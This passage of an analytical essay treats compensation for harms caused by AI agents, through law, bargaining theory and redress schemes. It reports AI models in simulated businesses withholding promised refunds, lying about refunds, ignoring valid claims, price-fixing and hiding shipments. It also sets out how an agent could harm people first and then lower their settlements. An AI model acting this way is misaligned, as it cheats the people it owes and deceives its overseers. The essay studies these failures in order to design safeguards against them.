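This argument is strongest for violence and weak for small harms, because few people live in fear of something like having their mailbox repainted. Nozick's other argument applies to small harms too. A voluntary exchange usually leaves both sides better off, and the seller can hold out for part of the gain. Full compensation only returns the victim to where they started, so the person who crosses the boundary keeps all of the gain that remains. If the agent may wake Ana and Ben without their consent for 40 in compensation, the firm keeps the remaining 60, but if they can refuse, they can ask for a share of it.

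Nozick stops short of forbidding every crossing without consent. SuperSummary's study guide to *Anarchy, State and Utopia* explains that he considers cases where getting consent is impossible or too expensive, as with accidents, and suggests that a very beneficial act might then go ahead without it. A rule against all crossings without consent would also make ordinary life risky, because anyone might break it by accident.

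Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive but might never have caused an accident. Those who gain safety from the ban should compensate that person for the disadvantage it causes. Nozick uses the same principle in his theory of the state. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains his argument that a dominant protection agency may stop people from enforcing their own rights in ways that endanger others, but must compensate the people it stops.

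This doesn't mean Ana owes the firm anything for refusing the deliveries, because they would certainly harm her, not just put her at risk. The point may matter when the agent restricts other people. If the agent closes a lane every night because its vans might hit a cyclist, people who can no longer use the lane are worse off, and the agent should count that loss.

### Ana's veto and the court's price

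*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the standard legal account of this choice. The law must first decide who has the entitlement, for example whether Taney may make noise or his neighbour Marshall may have silence. It must then decide how to protect that entitlement.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price they both accept. If a property rule protects Ana, she can refuse the deliveries or name her own price. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price set by somebody else, usually a court or another public body. Ana would then get that price even if she would have demanded more. Some entitlements are inalienable, which means the holder may not sell them, either at all or in certain circumstances. Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for restricting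 sales include harm to third parties, harms that nobody can value objectively, and doubts about the seller's judgement, for example when the seller is drunk.

A no-worse-off rule that lets the agent harm people and pay afterwards is a liability rule. In the legal version, a court works out the payment and has no stake in keeping it low. If the agent works it out instead, the rule is worse, because the agent benefits from a low payment.

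The law can protect the same entitlement differently against different people. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, Marshall can get Taney's house only if Taney agrees to sell, but the government can force a sale by eminent domain. A delivery firm is in Marshall's position, so an agent that works for a private owner should start from a property rule, and anyone who wants a liability rule instead should have to justify it.

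The most common reason is that bargaining may fail even when everybody could gain. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay an average of $100 for a park. The land, called Guidacres, belongs to 1,000 people, who each value their plot at $8,000. The park is therefore worth $10 million to the citizens, while the land is worth $8 million to its owners. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 to get a share of the gain, the total price rises above $10 million and the town doesn't get its park. The purchase can also fail if citizens claim not to care about the park, hoping that others will pay.

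The same thing could happen on a longer street where 20 neighbours each lose 2 from the noise, for the same total of 40. If each guesses that the firm is doing well and asks for 6, the bill is 120, and the firm drops a plan that would have earned it 100. Under a liability rule, a public body could set the price at 2 each, and the deliveries would go ahead.

Calabresi and Melamed admit that this has a drawback. When Taney says his land is worth $12,000 to him, nobody can be sure he is holding out, even if his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000, because he may be attached to the place. Since his true price is so hard to find, the government pays an objective value under eminent domain, which will be too much for some owners and too little for others. Underpayment is harder to accept under a no-worse-off rule, because it leaves the owner worse off.

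Accidents give a second reason for liability rules. A driver cannot find everyone they might hit and negotiate a price for injuries beforehand. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* gives the usual advice that property rules suit cases where a value is hard to set in advance and bargaining is easy, while liability rules suit cases where the value is easy to set and bargaining is hard. By this standard, Ana and Ben should have a property rule, since there are only two of them and nobody else knows how badly they sleep.

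The effort of asking people first is also a weaker excuse for the agent than for a careless driver. If the agent must pay everyone it harms, it has to find them and assess their losses anyway. When it knows in advance who they are, asking first takes little extra work, and the main difference is that they might refuse.

### When there is no time to ask

The case for acting first and paying later is strongest in emergencies. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1910), the steamship Reynolds had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come, so they kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they frayed or broke. Wind and waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

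The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately let the dock be damaged to save the ship. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. The court compared the case to that of a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

The judges also cited *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case about a boat that tied up at a private dock without permission during a storm. The dock owner's representative untied the boat, which drifted ashore and was damaged, and the dock owner was liable. Together, the two cases suggest that an emergency can take away an owner's right to refuse but not the right to payment.

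The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a similar example in 1978. A hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard breaks into a locked and empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker acted rightly but still owed the owner compensation. The hiker's justification does not depend on whether the owner would have agreed, though the owner might well have.

Two judges dissented in *Vincent* because they thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk of storm damage. The majority seems right that the owner did not give up payment just by letting ships moor there, but the dissent shows how the parties could have avoided the dispute by agreeing in advance what would happen in a storm. Ana and the firm could likewise agree, before the first emergency, which emergencies would justify waking her and at what price.

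Ordinary night deliveries have little in common with these cases. If the vans wait until morning, the firm earns less, but no ship is lost and nobody freezes. The agent also decides which orders to accept. If it promises somebody a parcel by 3 a.m. and then says it has no time to ask Ana, it has created the urgency itself, unlike the crew, who did not cause the storm. The rule should make no exception for emergencies that the agent could have avoided with reasonable planning.

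### What happened when lateness had a price

A liability rule may also change how people think about the harm. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week, calculated from their data.

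| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents had worried that frequent lateness might have serious consequences, and the fine suggested that a small charge was the worst that could happen. The other is that parents had thought of the teachers' patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The money went to the owners, not the teachers.

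The result may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in online surveys and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, people expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that the second explanation predicts. The survey does not refute the field study, because people may not know how they would behave after a hard day at work. But a designer should not assume that charging for a harm always makes it more common. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

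An AI agent that maximises profit may treat a payment as a price even if it has no guilt for the payment to relieve. If it can earn 100 by waking the two neighbours and paying them 40, it will do so whenever the rule allows. The designer therefore needs to distinguish the payment that repairs a loss from the penalty for acting without permission. If an agent that should have asked Ana can just pay her 30 afterwards, it has no reason to ask. An agent that acts without the required permission should also lose the remaining profit. In the neighbours' case, the firm would give up the remaining 60 as well as the 40 it owes them. This brings the firm back to zero only if somebody catches the agent, so the penalty has to be larger when the agent might escape notice.

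### Predicting that the owner would have agreed

People sometimes use someone else's property without asking because they are sure the owner would not mind. Psychologists have studied this as virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate.

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which explores language models as accounts of human moral judgement, includes a study of this kind. A stranger offers a man called Hank a sum such as $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property, and participants say whether doing it would be morally acceptable. The ten acts range from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and include painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter. A separate part of the study looks at how much compensation people would demand.

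The two parts let us compare the offer with the price of the damage. A neighbour who would accept a few hundred dollars for a blue mailbox would presumably agree to it for a share of $1 million. But nothing in the stranger's offer makes Hank share the money. Someone who approves because Hank could pay the neighbour is relying on potential compensation.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems reason in a similar way. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate about it. Because that often takes too much time or too many resources, the paper suggests that an AI system choose between less demanding substitutes, such as following a rule or simulating the negotiation. It cites evidence that people use a range of such substitutes.

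They tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it cannot contact. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule, such as the rule against interfering with other people's property, would benefit everyone involved. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker would gain, and not by much. The researchers compared four kinds of instruction:

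- When they asked only for a judgement, the models used very little computation and did reasonably well, but made more mistakes on the hard cases.
- When they told the models to find and apply the relevant rules, the models did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones.
- When they told the models to simulate a negotiation, the models were nearly perfect on both sets but produced the most text.
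- When they told the models to choose between rules and negotiation according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, accuracy was high and the amount of text fell in between.

These results show that a model can follow the method, but not that the method gives the right answers. Levine and colleagues wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and in the hard cases they treated the answer a simulated negotiation would reach as correct. This gave an advantage to a model told to simulate a negotiation. Unlike the delivery agent, the models also didn't profit from deciding that somebody would have agreed.

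A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that Ana will lose 30 from the noise and a 20% chance that she will lose 130, perhaps because she has an illness it doesn't know about. Ben loses 10 either way, and the agent plans to pay them 30 and 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the total of everyone's gains and losses is 60 in the first case and −40 in the second, an average of 40. If it spends 5 on asking Ana and stops when she refuses, the average is 0.8 × 60 − 5 = 43. Asking is better overall, but the firm keeps 60 if the agent doesn't ask and only 43 on average if it does. An agent that works for the firm should therefore not be the one to decide that a simulation is good enough.

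Even if the simulation were perfect, Ana would not actually have agreed. Goodin's objection to selling someone's house at a price they would have accepted applies here too. Levine and colleagues also measure mutual benefit by multiplying each party's gains, so a deal that pays Ana exactly 30 scores zero because she gains nothing. If the agent took the imagined negotiation seriously, it would have to offer her more than the minimum.

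Another of their examples uses the idea better. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has agreed to the noise. An AI system that knows this could recognise that the ban serves no purpose that night. The neighbours have actually consented, so the system only has to understand what the rule is for. Simulated consent is most useful when nobody can reach the person, as with the collaborator's file, and even then the agent should tell that person afterwards what it did.

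### A procedure for the delivery agent

The agent can decide whether to ask first by working through four questions in order.

1. **Could the harm be serious or permanent?** If so, the agent must not act without the person's agreement unless that is the only way to spare the same person something worse. The harms that the rule excludes from payment stay excluded.
2. **Can the agent reach the person in time?** If it can, it asks them and treats silence as a refusal.
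3. **If it cannot, is there a real emergency?** The emergency must be on the list that people agreed in advance, and the agent must not have caused it. The agent then acts in the least harmful way, tells the person as soon as possible and pays. If there is no emergency, it waits.
4. **Are there too many people to ask, or is bargaining failing because some of them are holding out?** The agent may ask an independent body to set a price or an exemption, but only for small harms that can stop at once if the estimates prove wrong.

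| Case | Cost of asking | Urgency | Harm | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular night deliveries past Ana and Ben | Two messages | None | Broken sleep, which builds up over time | Asks both first |
| Urgent medicine for a neighbour at 3 a.m. | Asking would itself wake Ana | High | One bad night | Delivers, then tells Ana and pays her |
| Faint noise that costs 400 households 0.1 each | More than the deliveries earn | None | Slight and easy to stop | Applies to an independent body |
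| Vans loud enough to damage Ana's hearing | One message | None | Permanent | Does not run them |

Reversibility matters because it lets people object after the harm has started. If Ana agrees to a month of deliveries and finds after three nights that she cannot bear them, the agent can stop the vans, pay her for the three nights and leave the street quiet again. Her agreement should therefore cover a fixed period and let her withdraw. If the harm were damage to her hearing, withdrawing would not repair it, so the agent would have to get the decision right before it acts.

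The agent should make its request in one plain message, because an AI system that is allowed to keep arguing could persuade her to accept a bad deal. The message should say when the vans would run, how loud they would be, what the firm offers, and that she will lose nothing by refusing.

Ben's agreement covers only his own sleep, so if Ana refuses, the vans stay away from her window at night. The agent may make her a better offer, find quieter vans or use another loading bay. If none of these works, the firm loses the 60 it would have kept, even if Ana is only holding out for more money. That loss seems acceptable with two neighbours and no emergency, because the agent cannot tell whether Ana is holding out or badly needs to sleep.

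## Setting the amount when the harm has weakened the person harmed

Ana's right to refuse keeps the vans away and gives her something to bargain with. If the agent runs the deliveries first and negotiates afterwards, she can no longer refuse the noise, and she may sign for much less than she lost. If the no-worse-off rule treats a signed settlement as proof of full compensation, the agent can satisfy it while leaving her worse off.

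### How the price depends on when they bargain

The mathematician John Nash published a theory of bargaining in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. Nash listed a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, such as treating parties in identical positions alike, and proved that only one solution meets them all. The parties choose the deal that maximises

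(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u is what a party gets from the deal and d is what they get without one. When the parties can pay each other in money and a unit is worth the same to both, each gets their disagreement point plus half of what the deal adds.

Suppose Ben is away, so the noise harms only Ana. If the agent asks her beforehand and she refuses, she keeps her quiet street and the firm earns nothing. With a payment of p, the firm gains 100 − p and Ana gains p − 30. The product of these gains is largest when p is 65, which leaves each 35 better off.

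Now suppose the agent runs the deliveries first. The firm has its 100 and Ana is at 20. If they cannot agree, she can claim 30 in court, with an even chance of winning and costs of 10 on each side. She expects to get 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5, and the firm expects to lose 0.5 × 30 + 10 = 25. Any payment between 5 and 25 leaves both better off than going to court, and splitting the gain from settling equally gives a payment of 15.

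Ana may also be behind on her rent and unable to wait for a court. Her alternative to settling is then worth nothing, and if the firm still expects a claim to cost it 25, they settle at 12.5. If the firm learned that she would drop the claim, it would have no financial reason to pay her.

| When they bargain | What Ana has without a deal | Payment | Ana ends at | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
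| Before the deliveries | A quiet street | 65 | 85 | 35 |
| Afterwards | A claim worth 5 | 15 | 35 | 85 |
| Afterwards, when she cannot wait | Nothing | 12.5 | 32.5 | 87.5 |

Ana signs in all three cases, so all three pass the rule, although she is at least 15 below the baseline in the last two. When she signs for 15, her signature shows only that she prefers 35 to the 25 she could expect without a deal, but the rule was supposed to compare 35 with the baseline of 50.

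### Why an agent may prefer to harm first

An agent that can work out this table has a reason not to ask Ana first. The firm keeps 35 if the agent bargains first and 85 if it wakes her first. Even if the firm had to pay her full loss of 30 afterwards, it would keep 70, so measuring the harm correctly does not remove the incentive.

The agent can also gain by making Ana's alternative worse. If q is her chance of winning, L her loss, and c the costs on each side, the settlement is

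qL + (c_firm − c_Ana) / 2,

as long as her claim is worth bringing. Each extra unit that a claim costs Ana therefore lowers the settlement by half a unit. The agent could add a form, ask for another document or reply slowly, and none of these would look like a harm in its accounts. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cases like this, in which each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail.

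The penalty for acting without permission takes the firm's remaining profit. This reverses the incentive to harm first if an overseer always catches the agent. If the agent sometimes escapes and settles for 15, harming first still pays on average unless the overseer catches it at least 59% of the time.

### Quick payments after the Gulf oil spill

In real compensation schemes, people also sign agreements after they have been harmed. In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP set aside $20 billion, and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which paid people and businesses for their losses. That December, Feinberg offered "quick pay" of $5,000 to individuals and $25,000 to businesses, within two weeks and without further documents. Claims Journal (2010) reported that recipients in return gave up the right to sue BP and other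 companies or to claim anything more from the facility.

The offer was open to the 166,000 people and businesses that had already received an emergency payment (PDB Magazine, *'Quick pay' offered for Gulf oil spill victims*, 2010). About two weeks after the announcement, the facility had paid out $43 million this way (Claims Journal, 2010).

People could get some money without signing a release. BET reported that those who had not decided whether to sue could take quarterly interim payments until August 2013. These payments protected people by making it easier to wait. But people signed within a year of the spill, when they could not know how long their losses would last. If Ana signed a similar release after a month and later found that the noise had damaged her hearing, she would have no claim for the damage.

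The facility as a whole paid more than $6 billion to 225,000 claimants in 18 months, and auditors generally rated it highly for fairness and efficiency, according to Claims Journal (2012). Courthouse News' *$64 Million More in Oil Spill Claims Paid* reports that the audit also found the facility had underpaid 7,300 people and businesses by $64 million, or nearly $8,800 each on average. The Department of Justice says the auditors examined tens of thousands of claim files to find such errors. This kind of check works less well for quick payments, because recipients did not have to submit further evidence of what they had lost.

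### What acceptance meant in the Horizon scheme

From about 1999, Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, sometimes showed false losses at branches. The Post Office held thousands of the postmasters who ran these branches liable for the losses, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme compensates postmasters for the false losses. The Post Office itself makes the offers, on the advice of independent panels.

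By the end of July 2024, claimants had accepted nearly 84% of the offers. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) rejected the argument, which people sometimes make, that this figure shows the scheme paid most claimants fairly. In a survey of claimants, 59% of those who had accepted were dissatisfied with the amount, and only 15% had accepted because they were satisfied. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, suggested that others may have been worn down by delay or negotiating tactics, desperate to avoid financial ruin, or unwilling to go on. In Nash's terms, such claimants have poor disagreement points.

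People can be unhappy with a fair offer, so dissatisfaction does not prove underpayment. But claimants' lawyers gave examples in which the Post Office raised its offer by more than £100,000 after a claimant rejected the first one. In its own analysis, the Post Office found that offers were higher on average for people who had lawyers when they claimed. This may be partly because people with large losses are more likely to hire a lawyer. Only 9% of the people surveyed had taken legal advice before claiming.

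In 2024 the government introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 and topped up earlier settlements to that amount. About 1,800 of the 2,424 claimants who had already settled were eligible for a top-up. The inquiry thought many of them had probably undervalued their claims, but also that many top-ups exceeded what people had lost. It could not tell how many were in each group.

People who took the offer also gave up their right to appeal, and people who asked for an individual assessment could not later take the £75,000 instead. The government did not pay for legal advice on this choice, which Williams called "unconscionable and wholly unfair".

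### The case for a quick fixed sum

A claimant may still be better off with a quick payment than with a long argument about the right amount. In the Horizon scheme, disputes in the formal procedure took 69 weeks on average. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in June 2026 that the government still could not promise to settle every claim that year. A fixed sum also spares people from having to prove decades-old losses with documents they no longer have.

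The United States has used a faster route to payment for people harmed by contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Speeds Up Millions in Payouts to Some Camp Lejeune Victims* (2026) reports that the government paid more than $421 million this way in about two months. Many claimants had waited years, but only about 12% of the more than 400,000 could use the faster route.

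The Post Office had a reasonable argument for making claimants choose. If they could return to the £75,000 at any time, more of them would try an assessment first, which would cost more and delay everyone. The inquiry saw some merit in this but proposed a compromise that would let claimants return to the fixed sum within three months after their first assessed offer.

The government has since reopened some of the settlements. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, announces an independent review, starting in November 2026, for people who accepted the fixed sum and think it undervalued their claim. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that they will submit a short written account to an independent assessor and can seek funded legal help. If a government doubts that signatures on its own standard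 offer settle the claims, an AI agent's designer should be at least as cautious about signatures the agent collects.

Ana would also lose out if the rule banned settlements below 30, since 15 now may be better for her than a lawsuit. The rule can let her take the money without treating her as fully compensated. The agent's running debt to her should fall by the 15 it paid, leaving 15 owed.

### When one side has the better negotiator

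Ana might use her own AI agent to bargain with the firm's. If hers is less capable, she may get a worse deal even when she can refuse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated sales between AI agents and found that sellers with weaker models earned 9.5% less on average than in negotiations between two strong models. The largest loss was about 14%, with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Buyers with weaker models paid only about 2% more.

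Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect with real belongings. Sixty-nine of the company's employees each had $100 to spend and let AI agents buy and sell for them. In some versions of the market, the company randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

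The participants did not seem to notice, rating the Opus deals at 4.05 and the Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, so Ana could not make up for a weak model just by asking it to be tough. The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers who all worked for the company that makes the models, but it is still a good reason not to rely on Ana's own view that a settlement was fair.

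Giving an agent better information may improve its deals less than a designer would expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this information but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. If the same happened on Ana's street, a firm that opened at 5 could pull the settlement down even if her agent knew that the firm had earned 100. It would be better to start the negotiation from an independent estimate of her loss.

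An agent may even accept a deal that loses money. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that whether agents did so depended on the model's capability, not on the prompt's structure. The agents also did not always split the surplus equally. Without a penalty for delay, buyers got about 40% of it with OpenAI's models and 73% with Qwen's. The payments of 65 and 15 in Ana's case are therefore only a rough guide to what real agents would agree to.

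None of these experiments involved someone the other side had already harmed. In Project Deal, a seller's agent could turn down a poor offer, and the seller would keep the snowboard. In the invented example, losing the right to refuse cuts Ana's payment by more than three quarters, far more than the loss these studies found from using a weaker model. Giving her a better negotiator is therefore useful, but the timing of the bargaining matters more.

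### What protects Ana after the harm

The firm and Ana could agree on the amount before the first van arrives, while she can still refuse, or a public body could publish a price list in advance. Either would stop the agent from using her weakness to lower the price, but the harm may turn out worse than expected. An agent that owes 30 whichever street it uses also has no reason to avoid one where people lose 45. The amount should therefore be a minimum, and Ana should be able to claim more.

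If nobody agreed on an amount, an independent assessor should value Ana's loss from her position before the harm. The assessor works out what would bring her from 20 back to 50, and ignores how urgently she needs the money. Her earlier position can be hard to prove, especially if the agent holds the records. Some postmasters could not produce documents because the Post Office had seized them. The inquiry said that decision-makers should accept a claimant's explanation for missing documents unless clear evidence contradicts it.

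If the case is still settled by bargaining, advice and the burden of proof affect how much Ana can get. The settlements below apply the formula above to invented chances of winning.

| What changes | Settlement | Ana ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 35 |
| Free advice raises her chance of winning to 70% | 21 | 41 |
| The firm must disprove her claim, which raises her chance to 90% | 27 | 47 |
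| The firm must disprove her claim and also pay her costs | 37 | 57 |

Advice alone helps her but does not restore her position. Putting the burden of proof on the firm does more to restore it, and is fair when the agent chose to act and kept the log of the vans. Under the terms in the last row, the firm overpays her by 7 because it would rather pay extra than cover both sides' costs. Those terms would also attract false claims, since a neighbour who slept soundly and had only a 20% chance of winning could settle for 16. The firm should therefore pay for advice up to a fixed limit, and cover the costs of a claim only if the van log makes the claim plausible.

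The person harmed should not have to give up the rest of the claim to receive the first payment. The Horizon scheme once limited interim payments to £10,000 and to people who could show hardship or ill health, but since July 2023 it has let claimants receive the whole of an offer without accepting it as final. With a payment on those terms, Ana could pay her rent and continue to argue about the remaining amount.

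This protection works only if the rule requires the payment. A firm that settles at 15 is paying to end the dispute, and if paying won't end it, the firm has little reason to offer anything. The rule should therefore make the agent pay, by a fixed date, whatever part of the loss it does not dispute. The agent may ask Ana for a release only after she has had advice, and only when it pays the rest of the independently assessed loss. The release should not cover harm that nobody knew about when she signed.

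## What AI agents have done when they owed compensation

The delivery agent in the running example is invented, and is assumed to keep money whenever its rule lets it. Researchers have recently recorded what real AI models do after causing a loss, in a simulated business, in a two-player game and on damaged computer systems.

### Refunds in a simulated vending business

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a simulation it runs in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with unhappy customers, who may demand refunds. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells the model to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that only the balance at the end of the year counts.

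Andon Labs did not impose a no-worse-off rule. The simulation's score doesn't subtract what the model still owes its customers, so each refund it withholds leaves its final balance higher by the full amount. The simulation therefore shows what models do when they owe money and nobody makes them pay, not whether they would follow a rule that required payment.

According to Claude World, an unofficial site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund to Bonnie, a customer who had complained about an expired Snickers bar, but never sent it. The model reasoned that every dollar counted and that answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50. In its end-of-year review, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives its average profit as $8,017.59, a record at the time, so Bonnie's refund would have been about 0.04%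 of that. If a no-worse-off rule counted promises as payment, the model's accounts would have shown that Bonnie had lost nothing.

Later models improved unevenly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deceptive practices, such as lying about refunds, but that Opus 4.8 showed none of these except price-fixing. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical action, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas some older models had given ethical reasons. Such restraint may disappear when a model expects no punishment.

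Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a partial step back. At one point, the model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. This is worrying if the model would find a similar excuse with real customers, but nobody loses anything when a simulated customer goes unpaid, so the remark is weak evidence of how the model would treat Ana.

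In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 in the Arena, a version of the simulation where several models run competing machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid them $655 and won despite paying more. During one of these runs, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens (the units of text it processes) by ignoring refund requests, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. Inc. Russia adds that the model never lied to customers directly, but deliberately ignored some who were owed a refund.

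Ignoring a claim can be harder to detect than breaking a promise. Opus 4.6 made its promise in writing, so a reviewer could compare it with the payments. But if an agent records a debt only after accepting a claim, it can avoid recording the debt by not replying. The rule should therefore require every claim to be recorded as a possible debt as soon as it arrives.

The refunds also cost little. GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 in refunds comes to about $109 a run, and the Japanese site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. Refunds therefore cost Sol, the winner, roughly 1.5% of its final balance. If Opus 5 had paid as much, it would still have come second. These totals do not show what share of valid claims either model paid, since one may have sold more faulty goods or received more complaints.

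The most recent results are mixed too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times but refused customers refunds, and that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Checking only refunds would miss these debts to suppliers.

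Agents seem able to score well without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, had the highest average balance of any model, at about $15,500. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned much less, but it also made business mistakes, such as sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Its low score is therefore poor evidence that treating customers well reduces earnings.

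These results all come from a small number of runs, six for each model in the latest solo tests. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers regard the results as individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing the models' reliability. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson still thinks the results matter, because people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has shown that current models do. The incentives may also have been unusually harsh. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work with Anthropic, says that the Arena prompt for Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down agents that performed badly.

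### Paying a partner after exploiting them

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave models a direct way to compensate someone they had harmed. The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets the best result and leaves the other with the worst. If both defect, both do worse than if both had cooperated.

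The players were two copies of the same model. The researchers told them how the previous round had ended, and each copy decided whether to apologise. A copy that apologised could also transfer penalty points, which raised its own penalty and lowered its partner's by the same amount. Both copies then saw any apologies and transfers and chose once more whether to cooperate. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of four models, four previous outcomes and three sets of penalties, for 480 records in total.

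In 120 of these records, the first copy had defected while its partner cooperated. All four models apologised every time, but they differed in whether they paid and what they did next.

| Model | Paid after exploiting its partner | Average payment | Payers that defected again | Partners that cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 9 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
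| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The agents paid something in 81 of the 120 cases, although nothing required them to. Some excuses for not paying were poor. In one record, Gemini said it could not take on extra penalty points, even though its penalty was 0 and its partner's was 10.

Whether the payments were large enough depends on the baseline. Ufeoshi and colleagues did not set a target, but we can work out from their penalties how much would have restored the partner. The exploited partner's penalty was always 10.

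| Penalty setting | Partner's penalty if both had cooperated | Payment needed to restore it | Partner's penalty if both had defected | Payment needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Harsh | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation seems the fairer baseline, because the partner did cooperate and would have had that result if the agent had too. Full repair then takes an average of 7 points across the three settings. Mistral paid every time, but its average payment of 3.5 points covered only half of this, while GPT-5.5 covered about 63%. If the delivery agent paid in the same proportion as Mistral, Ana would get 15 for her loss of 30. These are averages, so some individual payments may have been enough, especially in the harsh setting, where 5 points sufficed.

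With mutual defection as the baseline, full repair takes an average of about 2.7 points, and Mistral appears to have overpaid. An agent that could choose its own baseline could therefore describe the same payment as generous or as half of what it owed. Gemini's reasoning in one record suggests a third standard, which is to share the penalty equally. It transferred 5 points, leaving both players at 5. Although an equal split may look fair, it restores the player who suffered the loss only if that player's baseline is 5.

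Payment was also an unreliable sign that an agent would stop harming its partner. Of the 81 agents that paid after exploiting a partner, 21 defected again straight away. Both copies cooperated in 3 of the 14 cases in which Claude paid, and in 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without paying. Gemini cooperated in all 22 cases in which it apologised without paying. Someone judging whether an agent has repaired a harm should therefore check separately whether it paid and whether it has stopped.

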